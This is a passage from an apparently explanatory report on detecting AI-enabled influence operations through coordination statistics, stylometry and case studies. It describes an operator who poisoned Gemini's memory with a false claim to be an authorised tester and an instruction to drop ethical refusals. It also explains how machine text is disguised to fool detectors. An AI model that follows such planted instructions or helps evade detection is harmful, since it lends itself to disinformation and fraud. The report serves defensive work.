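The mean AUC was about 0.75. Using only each account's most suspicious partner and that pair's single lowest p-value gave a mean of 0.63, so accumulating evidence helped. Results varied widely between operations. The method ranked the Venezuelan accounts almost perfectly, but on Iran 6 it placed a random control account above a random campaign account about two times in three. The researchers' eight variants scored between 0.22 and 0.56 on Iran 6, and six did worse than guessing.

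One possible reason is that the null model doesn't account for shared interests. Genuine supporters of a cause repost the same obscure articles, and the control accounts came from the same conversations as the campaign accounts, so the controls could look more coordinated than the operation did. Another weakness is that the researchers estimate an item's popularity from data that include the campaign. In the UAE dataset, 86% of the scored accounts belonged to the operation, so a hashtag that only the operation promoted would look popular. The method still worked fairly well there.

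The activity requirement also excluded about half of the campaign accounts. In Iran 4, only 227 of 2,519 accounts were active enough to be scored. An operator with thousands of accounts that post a few times each would avoid this test.

### How strong a signal has to be

The AUC tables show how well a method did on operations that a platform had already found. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, asked whether a group of a given size could be found at all, using the timing of actions instead of the choice of items. For each item that two accounts had both acted on, they measured how soon one account followed the other and compared the delay with 100 simulations in which the accounts acted independently. They then combined the results across items into one p-value for the pair.

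The researchers turned each p-value into a score, −ln *p* − 1, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for independent pairs. They call the average score of the pairs inside a coordinated group the group's signal strength. A signal strength of 1.2 corresponds to a geometric mean p-value of about 0.11, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. Each pair would be slightly suspicious, but no single pair would justify action.

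Suppose 50 coordinated accounts are hidden among 10,000. Of the 49,995,000 pairs of accounts, 1,225 lie inside the group. With a signal of 1.2, the scores of those 1,225 pairs add up to about 1,470, while the total for a random set of 50 accounts averages 0 with a standard deviation of 35. The group would be easy to spot if the defender knew which accounts to check, but there are about 3 × 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 accounts from 10,000, and some innocent sets will have high totals by chance.

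Iannucci and colleagues calculated how strong the signal must be to overcome this problem. For a group of *k* accounts among *n*, where the group is small, the limit for any test is

√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)) = √(2 × ln 200 / 49) ≈ 0.47

Below that value, no test is reliable, however much computing power the defender has, because the probabilities of a false alarm and of missing a real group add up to at least 0.34. Once the signal exceeds about 0.66, checking every possible set of 50 accounts would work, but there are 10¹³⁵ sets, too many for any computer to check. Nobody has proved whether any test succeeds between the two values.

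A practical test has to take a shortcut. The simplest is to add up all 50 million scores and see whether the total is unusually high, but the random variation in that total is about 7,071, far more than the group's 1,470. A better shortcut, the spectral test, looks for the strongest overall pattern in the table of scores by calculating its largest eigenvalue. It works once the signal exceeds

√*n* / (*k* − 1) = 100 / 49 ≈ 2.04

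A signal of 1.2 therefore falls in what Iannucci and colleagues call the hard regime, where the group is detectable in principle but neither fast test finds it. They have not ruled out that some other fast method would do better for groups this small. All these limits are approximations that become more accurate as the numbers grow.

The same formulas, with their versions for larger groups, show how much the sizes matter:

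| Group and population | Limit for any test | Limit for the two fast tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 among 10,000 | 0.81 | 5.26 |
| 50 among 10,000 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 200 among 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 50 among 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

An operator with 200 accounts can therefore hide much better by splitting them into ten cells of 20 that act separately from one another. The defender's best response is to compare fewer accounts. Narrowing the population from 10,000 to 1,000 while keeping the whole group reduces the signal that a fast test needs from 2.04 to 0.58. SynchroTrap similarly compared only accounts that shared an IP address or a target.

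Combining several kinds of behaviour also makes coordinated accounts easier to find. Suppose the 50 accounts coordinate their hashtags, links, replies and reposts equally strongly, and the four sets of scores are independent. Adding the scores makes the group's average four times as large but only doubles the random variation, because independent errors partly cancel out. The signal is then twice as strong relative to the variation, so the limits fall by half, to about 0.23 for any test and 1.02 for the fast ones. A group with a signal of 1.2 would be hard to find through its hashtags alone and easy to find with all four behaviours. In general, combining *M* equally strong, independent signals divides the limits by √*M*.

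### What happened with 26 real operations

Iannucci and colleagues measured the signals of 26 known influence operations in seven kinds of behaviour, including hashtags, links, mentions and reposts. They tested 199 networks, including a pooled network for each operation that combined all seven behaviours. In the networks where the theory predicted easy detection, the spectral method recovered a substantial part of the operation, with a median F1 between 0.35 and 0.66 depending on the null model. Where the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible, the median F1 was at most 0.04.

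The researchers had a large advantage over defenders because they already knew which accounts belonged to each operation. This let them measure the signal directly and tell the spectral method how many accounts to look for. A defender investigating an unknown campaign would have to guess which accounts were involved and how many there were.

The prediction also depended on what counted as chance. The researchers tried four null models:

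- The first spreads actions evenly over the whole period in which anyone performed that kind of action. It rated 84% of layers easy.
- Another spreads each account's actions evenly over its own active period, and rated 81% easy.
- A stricter one keeps the date of each action and each account's usual hours, so two people who both post over breakfast no longer look synchronised. It rated 54% easy.
- The strictest draws each action's time from the times at which all accounts acted on the same item, so a rush to share breaking news no longer looks suspicious. It rated 36% easy.

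A stricter model flags less innocent synchrony, but it also misses some coordination. The last model found no signal in half of the layers, partly because the data contain only a sample of ordinary accounts, so often just two accounts had acted on an item. When each had acted once, the model had nothing to compare them with and treated their timing as ordinary. None of the four models allows for both daily habits and viral items.

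Combining behaviours helped less than the √*M* rule predicts. With seven kinds of behaviour, the rule would reduce the limits by a factor of about 2.6. But it assumes that every pair of accounts has a score for every kind of behaviour, and in a typical operation the average pair had acted on a common item in only 1.34 of the seven. The rule also assumes that the same accounts coordinate in every kind of behaviour, but different parts of an operation did different jobs; for example, some accounts reposted and others replied.

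When only some behaviours carry a signal, combining them can make detection harder. If the 50 accounts had a signal of 1.2 in hashtags and none in the other three behaviours, the combined signal would still be 1.2 but the random variation would double, so the effective signal would fall to 0.6. In the real data, every operation that was easy to detect after pooling was already easy to detect in at least one kind of behaviour. Pooling was still useful in one respect, because the four null models agreed on 65% of the operations after pooling but on only 22% of the separate layers. A defender who doesn't know which behaviour a campaign has coordinated may want both the pooled and the separate results.

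### A dense group in almost every network

Many coordination studies search for a group of accounts with unusually strong links and present it as the campaign. To test this step, Iannucci and colleagues repeatedly removed the account contributing least until they reached the densest group they could find. They then repeated the search 100 times with shuffled link strengths to see whether the original group was denser than chance would produce.

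Depending on the null model, the search found a significantly dense group in 181 to 192 of the 199 layers, but only 84 to 143 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would have. Even in layers where detecting the operation was impossible according to the theory, the search usually found a dense group, and the typical group there had almost no overlap with the operation.

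The spectral method gave similar results on the pooled data. The median precision of its groups was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the null model, so most of the accounts in a typical group were ordinary controls. These controls really did act in closer synchrony than the campaign's accounts, with a signal 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong, so a stricter similarity threshold would tend to remove the campaign first.

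This happens partly because the shuffling test wrongly assumes that links are independent of one another. If account A reacts to the same news as B, and B to the same news as C, then A and C probably do too. Shuffling breaks up these triangles, so almost any real community looks dense compared with the shuffled network, and a fan club or a local news audience would pass the test as easily as a troll farm.

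Comparing suspect accounts with ordinary ones is a better check, provided the ordinary accounts are well chosen. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pantè and others that re-examined claims that several states had coordinated their influence operations. The statistical evidence for that coordination disappeared once the researchers included organic control accounts.

The control accounts in the standard datasets also have weaknesses. Both October 2026 papers used the same public collection, whose compilers chose control accounts by the hashtags and dates of each operation and took at most 100 posts from each on those dates. Campaign accounts have much longer records, which can make the same pair of posts look more unusual for them than for the controls. This difference may explain why the two crudest null models recovered more of the operations than the stricter models did, even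 though they also found synchrony among the controls, where a correct model would have found none.

The collection also contains only operations that Twitter caught. Campaigns whose accounts posted at more natural hours may be missing from it, so a method that scores well on these 26 operations could do worse on those still running.

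## Using writing style across many documents

Coordination networks miss accounts that share no links or hashtags and post at natural hours. Such accounts may still share writing habits if one person or one model writes for all of them. Stylometry links texts to a source by measuring their writing style. A short post contains little evidence of style, so defenders usually need many texts that they have reason to think belong together.

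### From function words to style embeddings

According to *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), early stylometry counted function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", along with patterns of grammar and characters. Writers need function words for any subject and rarely choose them with care, so their preferences tend to carry over from one text to the next.

Burrows's Delta, a standard measure of difference in writing style, uses the most common words in a collection of texts. For each word, it calculates how many standard deviations a text's rate of use is above or below the collection's average. The Delta between two texts is the average absolute difference between these scores. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of words on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A text with a rate of 7.5% scores +1.5 and a text with a rate of 4.5% scores −1.5, so "the" contributes a difference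 of 3. Averaging over a hundred or more such words gives a distance that depends more on the writer's habits than on the topic.

These counts need a lot of text. A writer who uses "the" for 6% of words will typically use it once in a 20-word post, but it wouldn't be unusual for them not to use it at all. If each word were an independent draw, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, which would hide most differences between writers. Combining 100 such posts would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.5 points.

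Style embeddings replace hand-picked features with a model trained on texts by many known authors. The model learns to give similar lists of numbers to texts by the same author, even on different subjects, and dissimilar lists to texts by different authors. A style embedding should place one person's complaint about electricity prices near the same person's comments on football, whereas the semantic embeddings that group scripts by meaning would place it near a stranger's complaint about electricity prices.

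Style and subject are hard to separate completely. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) cites earlier research showing that features that capture content are important to stylometry's performance. Two accounts may therefore look alike partly because they discuss the same election, so a defender needs to compare them with organic accounts on the same subject.

When people write their own posts, a shared style can point to a person. *Unfair Mistakes* describes how researchers have used stylometry to link dark web accounts to ordinary ones and to find sockpuppets, which are accounts that one person runs while pretending to be several. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 one Reddit comment at a time, with no web access or list of candidates. The model named the right username for 31% of comments, and for 69%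 of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

This ability depends on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, named none of the Reddit accounts that had no earlier activity in the same forum. This is a problem for defenders because new fake accounts have no such history, while honest people who post under pseudonyms often do. An operator who uses a language model also leaves few personal habits in the text, since AI rewriting makes different people's prose more alike. When three models rewrote 300 personal narratives for *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a stylometric comparison matched between 1% and 14% of the rewrites to their originals.

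### Machine, model and operator

If a language model writes the posts, a defender might use their style to infer that a machine wrote them, that the same model wrote them all, or that they came from the same prompt or operator. The evidence is strongest for machine authorship and weakest for a common operator, which the defender most wants to establish.

Machine authorship has become easy to detect in long texts that nobody has disguised. Desai and colleagues tested frontier models on 36,427 documents from a collection that averaged 751 words per document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the English human ones, about as good as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. Simple methods also do well. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) used classifiers based on 14 features,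 such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. They exceeded 90% accuracy for seven of eight models and reached 79% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Text that a person drafts and a model edits is harder to classify. Shan and colleagues found that AI-written texts had more varied vocabulary than human ones and higher entropy, meaning they spread their words more evenly. AI editing increased variety only slightly and reduced entropy, so a detector trained on AI-written text may miss edited text. Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that "LLM-generated text" has no consistent definition, because people edit what models write and also pick up habits from them. Even correctly identifying a post as AI-written does not show that it belongs to a campaign.

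### Naming the model

Desai and colleagues also asked frontier models which model had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated with 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight.

Some of the clues were small. According to the detectors' explanations, Gemini mixed curly and straight quotation marks and gave invented people in news articles the same common names, and Claude put spaces around dashes. An operator could remove such marks with a short script, but removing traits such as dry wit or a habit of hedging would be harder.

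The detectors almost never identified the exact version of a recent model. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The detectors also confused companies, and the three strongest attributed at least 89% of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. This fits reports that Chinese companies had trained models on Claude's outputs (distillation). A defender who sorted posts by apparent company could therefore put users of three unrelated services in one group.

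In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how well these differences survive editing. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, and trained a simple classifier on formatting, grammar, word choice and embeddings. It identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. After another model had paraphrased every answer and a program had removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy was still 56%. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Meta's Llama models, accuracy on the original answers was 61% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

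The classifier had the advantage of training examples from every candidate model and answers that were mostly over 50 words long. A defender looking at short posts doesn't know which models are candidates. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) likewise describes attribution as strong for model families but sensitive to the prompt and to the settings that control word choice.

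### Why a shared model does not mean a shared operator

Suppose 10,000 accounts on a platform post text from one popular model, and one operator runs 50 of them. A tool that perfectly identified the model behind each text would put all 10,000 accounts in one group. Two accounts picked at random from that group would have about a 1 in 41,000 chance of both belonging to that operator. Better attribution can't improve this figure, because the other 9,950 accounts use the same model. The tool can still help rule out links between accounts, since two accounts that consistently use different models are less likely to be following the same instructions, though an operator can switch models.

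Shared traits would be better evidence of a link between accounts if they came from a model that few people use. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish a base model from versions they had trained further. If an operator trained a private version that nobody else had, two accounts that shared its traits would probably share an operator or a supplier. But the researchers had samples from both the base model and the further-trained versions, and a defender would rarely have any from a private model.

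The text also depends on the software between the user and the model. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) generated 1,079 Russian texts through four channels, each pairing a model with a program used to access it. Two of the programs added hidden instructions that the researchers could not reconstruct, so they could not separate the model's influence from the program's. A style that looks specific to one operator may come from a writing app with thousands of customers.

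Prompts leave traces of their own. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to help companies detect stolen system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into a particular product. The method sends the same questions to the original product and the suspected copy, several times each, and converts the answers to embeddings. It then checks whether the suspect's answers resemble the original's more than answers from an unrelated prompt on the same subject do. This comparison is necessary because any two correct answers to a factual question will be similar.

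Across 288,000 responses, the choice of prompt explained on average 24.4% of the variation in how similar answers were. It explained 43% on mathematics problems, where reasoning can be set out in many ways, and less than 2% on a general knowledge test. The AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model, and averaged 0.725 when they ran on different models. Adding an instruction to write formally reduced the AUC almost to chance on one task with short answers.

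Chen and colleagues describe the method as a way to verify suspected copies, not to discover them. It can't be applied to a collection of political posts, because the defender did not choose the questions those posts answer. It might suit scams better. Pitumpe and Rahmati's system has already held long conversations with recruiters, and a defender could put the same 25 questions to two scam chatbots that seemed to be related. However, Chen and colleagues' experiments used single questions from standard tests, so the method may not be as accurate in a long conversation. A match also wouldn't show who was running the chatbots. People steal and copy prompts, which is why the study was done, so one prompt can have many users, as a phishing kit can.

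Defenders don't control the prompts behind the texts they compare, so they may mistake similar requests from different people for the work of one operator. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that, for all five models tested, stories from basic prompts were much more alike than stories from detailed ones. Two strangers who type the same simple request may therefore get closely matching texts, while an operator with elaborate instructions may get more varied ones. This means the most similar texts are not necessarily the most likely to come from one campaign.

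### What pooling adds

Style evidence becomes much stronger when a defender can combine many texts from one source. Suppose a detector scores each post, and machine-written posts score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than human ones, with both sets of scores following bell curves of the same spread. The curves overlap so much that the score of a single post gives almost no indication of whether a machine wrote it.

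The difference between a random machine score and a random human score has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(0.3/√2) = 0.58, where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. Averaging the scores of *n* independent posts from each source leaves the mean difference at 0.3 but divides the spread by √*n*. The AUC becomes

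Φ(0.3 × √*n* / √2)

This is 0.86 for 25 posts and 0.98 for 100. The table also shows what happens when two of the assumptions fail.

| | 1 post | 25 posts | 100 posts | 400 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent posts, all from a machine | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half of the suspect's posts written by a person | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Consistent differences between sources account for 10% of the variation in scores | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

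A gap of 0.3 represents a hard case, such as short posts or text that an operator has disguised. In full, undisguised documents, Shan and colleagues found a gap of about two standard deviations in vocabulary variety alone.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They showed that detection can remain possible with many texts as models approach human writing, although they accepted other researchers' argument that it would become impossible for a single text. They measured the gap between human and machine writing by total variation distance, δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text.

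If δ is 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUC of at most about 0.6 on one text. With enough independent texts, its AUC approaches 1 as long as δ is above zero. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/δ², so if a model's distance from human writing halves, the defender needs about four times as many. These results assume a detector that has the exact probability of every text under both sources, which no real detector has.

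Chakraborty and colleagues also found that a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. Averaging two independent scores should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81. The researchers trained a new classifier on pairs of texts, so pooling scores alone probably does not explain the gain. The models they tested, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, are now very old.

Even with pooling, most flagged accounts can be false positives when machine-run accounts are rare. If one account in a thousand is machine-run, and a defender has 100 posts per account and a false positive rate of 1%, only 7% of the flagged accounts would be machine-run under the table's most favourable assumptions. With 400 posts per account, the defender could catch about 99% of the machine-run accounts while flagging one organic account in 10,000, and about nine in ten flagged accounts would be machine-run.

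### When the posts are not independent

The more serious problem, shown in the table's last row, is that people write in consistent ways, so a person whose first post scores high tends to score high on the next. More posts give a more accurate average for that person, but they don't remove the difference between that person and everyone else. If such differences account for a tenth of the total variation among both human and machine sources, the AUC levels off at 0.75 however many posts the defender collects. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem likewise shows that dependent texts require larger samples.

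Analyzing more documents makes false accusations more likely for some honest writers. Geng and Poibeau cite research showing that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than others. If a writer's natural style scores 0.3 standard deviations above the human average, one post will rarely lead to an accusation, but 100 posts together will make the writer look like a machine.

Comparing texts with the wrong kind of human writing can also mislead. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, scored texts by how probable their words were under a language model. Human-written news differed from human-written fiction by 0.50 on this scale, but from machine-written fiction by 0.16. A defender who used news articles as the baseline would have found the human-written fiction more suspicious than the machine-written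 fiction.

Chen and Wang focused mainly on accounts that keep posting. A defender who flags an account as soon as one post looks machine-written will eventually flag nearly everyone. If a detector judges human posts correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it misjudges at least one of 100 human posts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Their alternative is a series of bets that starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each new post, the program picks a known human text, scores both, and bets on the difference between the scores. If the account's scores have the same average as the human texts, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Flagging an account when the stake reaches 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, however long the account posts. If the scores keep differing in one direction, the program shifts its bets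 that way and the stake grows. A version of the test also ignores differences below a chosen margin, because human writers also differ from one another.

In experiments with news about the 2024 Olympics, the best versions of the program needed about 100 articles on average to identify a machine source with ideal settings. When the program had to estimate its settings from the first few texts, many versions needed about 300, and some exceeded the promised false positive rate.

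Pooling also assumes that the texts share one source. In the table's second row, a person wrote half of the suspect account's posts, which halves the average gap, so the defender needs four times as many posts to reach the same AUC. If the machine wrote only a fifth of them, the defender would need 25 times as many. Operators who hijack real accounts create such mixtures unintentionally, because the owner's old posts remain on the account.

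One solution is to look for the point where the style changes. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system called StyloCPA, which follows an account's posts over time and looks for sudden shifts that suggest someone has sold or automated the account. Suppose an account has 300 posts by its owner followed by 100 by a machine. With a gap of 0.3, pooling all 400 posts gives an AUC of 0.86, while using only the last 100 gives 0.98. A defender who searches every account for a turning point will find some by chance, so the search must allow for these false alarms. An account that alternates between human and machine posts has no single turning point.

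### Style under deliberate evasion

Operators can try to make machine text look human. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether the style of machine text survives seven such attempts on Reddit comments, including paraphrasing, imitating a person's style and retraining a model to fool a detector.

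The researchers compared four detectors. FastDetectGPT and Binoculars measure how predictable a text's words are to a language model. StyleDetect compares a text's style embedding with those of 100 reference texts from the unaltered model. SemDetect uses the same 100 texts but compares meaning, so the researchers could check whether the references alone explained StyleDetect's results.

| Detector | Average AUC across evasion attempts | AUC after a model was retrained to fool FastDetectGPT |
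|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Binoculars | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| SemDetect | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| StyleDetect | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Retraining made FastDetectGPT worse than guessing but hardly affected StyleDetect, even when it targeted StyleDetect directly. The most effective of the seven attempts against StyleDetect used a tool that imitates a chosen person's style, which lowered StyleDetect's AUC to 0.87. But the same tool made the text easier for Binoculars to detect, raising Binoculars' AUC from 0.79 to 0.92. A defender who runs both kinds of detector is therefore harder to fool than one who runs only one.

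The researchers then averaged scores over several texts and measured performance only at false positive rates of up to 1%. On Reddit, text from a model retrained to fool FastDetectGPT became detectable with about five samples. A stronger rewriting method evaded every detector on single texts. Its Reddit text stayed hard to detect with up to about 50 samples, but about five blog posts were enough to detect it.

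These results come from small models, mainly with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The texts were only 32 to 128 tokens long. Larger models may follow instructions about style more closely, so the 0.95 figure may not hold for them.

StyleDetect had 100 reference texts, which a defender might lack, but these need not come from the model that wrote the text being tested. On text from Qwen3-14B, the AUC at low false positive rates was 0.92 with reference texts from the same model, and 0.91 and 0.88 with reference texts from two other models. A defender can therefore detect machine text without knowing which model wrote it. For the same reason, a match is weak evidence of which model wrote a text and even weaker evidence of who was using it. Replacing the references with 100 posts from a known campaign would probably not solve this, because other people's AI-written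 posts would match them too.

Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that defenders should judge each source by several of its texts at once, and note that platforms already keep users' full histories. Operators can respond by posting very little from each account, which would also keep them out of Silva and colleagues' coordination test.

Defenders can then pool posts across a cluster of accounts. With a gap of 0.3, two posts from one account give an AUC of 0.62, while two from each of 50 accounts give 0.98 if the same operator runs them all and the posts are independent. If half of the accounts belong to strangers who write their own posts, the AUC falls to 0.86. Accounts grouped by similar wording tend to have similar style scores whoever runs them, so style scores add more evidence when the defender has grouped the accounts by devices, payment details or page code.

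## What exposed real AI-enabled campaigns

Silva and colleagues, like most researchers who test ways of finding coordinated accounts, used operations that a platform had already caught, so their work doesn't show how defenders find a campaign in the first place. Investigations published in 2025 and 2026 partly answer that question. In some, the first clue was repeated text or behaviour. In others, it was an exposed server, an operator's own reports or a tip from another company, and repetition helped later, when defenders were looking for the rest of the network.

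### From refusals to leaked prompts

The best-known early case is fox8, a network of automated Twitter accounts that researchers Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described in 2023. Its software apparently posted whatever ChatGPT returned, including some refusals that contained the words "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched for that phrase, then looked for accounts that behaved alike, because people also post the phrase when they quote or mock a chatbot. They identified 1,140 accounts that used stolen pictures, promoted suspicious websites, and replied to and reposted one another. The refusals were a valuable starting point because AI-text detectors of the time could not tell these accounts from human ones.

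Such slips still occur, but the recent examples are mostly leaked prompts, like AutoBait's exposed instructions. Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes a network of more than 500 pro-Russian Telegram accounts, some of which accidentally published the prompt behind their replies. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika review of influence operations, reports the same mistake in articles and headlines from CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. It also describes Falsos Amigos, a network very likely run from China. An image address in the code of one Falsos Amigos site contained what looked like a request for a "vibrant and sleek logo design".

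Operators can prevent these slips, and leaked refusals are probably the easiest to prevent. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* examines "American Patriot", a Telegram channel whose Russian-speaking operator told Google's Gemini that he was an authorised security tester. The software saved this as a fact in a memory file that it reloaded at the start of every session. He later had it save an instruction to carry out requests without ethical refusals. If the model follows that instruction, it produces no refusal text that could end up in a post.

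The same man made other mistakes. On its first night, his posting program published every 20 minutes without a break, and Russian slang appeared in posts that supposedly came from an American veteran. When he woke up, he noticed both problems and opened a new Gemini session to fix them, so outsiders had about one night to spot the pattern.

The chance of a visible slip also depends on volume. Suppose one post in 10,000 contains a leaked prompt. A network that publishes 100,000 posts would leak about ten, while one that publishes 300 would have only a 3% chance of leaking any. Searching for leaked prompts is therefore more likely to find large operations that nobody supervises closely.

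### The same complaint under every post

Repetition also exposed the OrdinAIry People accounts, even without a leaked prompt. Graphika found the network in late 2024. Its accounts posed as ordinary people, such as US citizens living near the southern border or Arab immigrants in America, and commented on politics in several languages.

On 12 December 2024, a Telegram channel about Latin American migration reposted a clip of a Peruvian police officer, dressed as the Grinch, raiding a drug den. Within minutes the network had left 28 comments. Many treated the raid as a sign of the US government's misplaced priorities, and some brought up Ukraine. Under a skincare advert, the same accounts left 45 comments about the Israel-Hamas war and US immigration policy.

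The timing alone would prove little, because a popular post can attract dozens of genuine comments within minutes. But genuine readers would mostly have written about the Grinch, and independent people are unlikely to ignore a post's subject in the same way. Graphika thinks the accounts ignored the subject because their prompts specified grievances to raise, whatever the post was about. The accounts also shared profile pictures, changed their profiles at the same time and used similar phrasing. Graphika doesn't say which of these clues it noticed first.

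Telegram users noticed as well. Some called the accounts bots, and administrators deleted comments and banned accounts, but the network was still active a year later. Complaints are less useful when people don't recognise a campaign. Meta found that people who saw the bait posts of its gift-card fraud network often took them for ordinary spam. It also removed about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, that posed as charities and animal rescuers. Many donors never learned they had been cheated, so they had no reason to report the accounts.

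### Seventy news sites, three minutes apart

Repetition was more clearly an early clue in a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An operator used the company's Claude models to run about 70 fake news sites, with articles credited to invented journalists. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on and spread the articles.

On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anthropic, which was already investigating influence operations in the region, treated this as a sign of coordination.

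The operator made some effort to vary the output, rewriting individual source stories with opposite political slants for different audiences and adjusting the tone of the Congo articles for each region. But the sites still covered the same story at the same time, and the articles remained recognisably alike despite the changes in tone.

Real newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency also publish near-identical articles within minutes of each other, so the match needed confirmation. Most of the fake accounts were created in June and July 2025, when the websites appeared. The strongest evidence was that the sites shared a deployment identifier, a label from the system that put them online, which tied the network to one account. The Congo-focused outlet became the network's most popular, but many of its followers were fake personas.

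Operators sometimes need repetition to manage their own work. The gift-card network put coded strings in its captions, which Meta believes were tracking markers like those legitimate marketers use to see which advert brought in a customer. A language model could reword every caption, but the operator would still need some kind of code to know which posts had worked.

The repetition can also be visible only to the AI company. One man in rural Bangladesh wrote a program, "fake_news_3.py", that prompted Claude for Bengali fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. He spread his activity over 29 Claude accounts. The known total was at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is what 100 runs of the program would produce. The batches could have linked the 29 accounts, but viewers of the resulting Facebook, YouTube and TikTok videos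 couldn't see them. Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried the videos.

### American Patriot: one channel and nothing to compare it with

Trend Micro exposed American Patriot by discovering the operator's infrastructure, which revealed his prompts, scripts and working sessions. Template reuse had little to do with the exposure. Trend Micro dates the discovery to May 2026 but says it first reported the research to customers in February.

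The operator started the channel in February 2021 and ran it by hand for years. At first he mostly forwarded posts promoting cryptocurrency tokens, and later paired links to mainstream news with slogans from QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. In September 2025 he began using AI, first for images and then for complete posts. His scripts sent Gemini a news story with a standing instruction to act as the channel's administrator, imitate the cryptic, military style of QAnon's anonymous "Q" and find the story's "hidden angle". He could approve each post or let the program publish without him. After posting through the first night, the program posted nothing between 3 and 6 a.m. US Eastern time and sent a greeting at 7.

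The channel used political content to support a fraud. Its subscribers were "mammoths", Russian slang for easy victims. The operator asked Gemini how much he could earn, once his chatbot had 5,000 active users, from one "pump and dump", in which he would talk up a token's price and then sell it to his followers. He also offered subscribers a cryptocurrency wallet that was really a remote-access program. About 1,300 of the channel's messages mentioned Russia, Ukraine or related terms, but none argued for Russian interests, and Trend Micro concluded that money was the likelier motive.

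The channel had about 17,000 subscribers. The operator emptied at least one victim's wallets and broke into 29 WordPress administrator accounts, but the token he promoted brought no meaningful returns.

Searching for similar accounts would have found nothing here, because the campaign used only one channel. Comparing the channel's recent posts with its older ones might have shown that AI had started writing the posts, but many honest channel owners also began using AI in those years.

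Google was better placed to find a pattern. The operator rotated through 73 Gemini keys, probably stolen, that let his programs use other people's accounts. If the same persona instructions arrived through dozens of unrelated customers' keys, that would be strong evidence that one person was using all of those keys. The key-rotation software would be weaker evidence, because he published it on GitHub, where anyone could copy it.

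### Operators who wrote up their own work

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation called Dark Clark and an Iranian one called Bogus Bylines. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content.

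These reports described the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank that the operators appear to have controlled through a fake persona named Mia Clark. It recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that much of what the center published was original work by these researchers. Text matching or AI-text detection would therefore have flagged little of it. The operators also used ChatGPT for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts, and some of this material circulated widely enough to prompt official denials.

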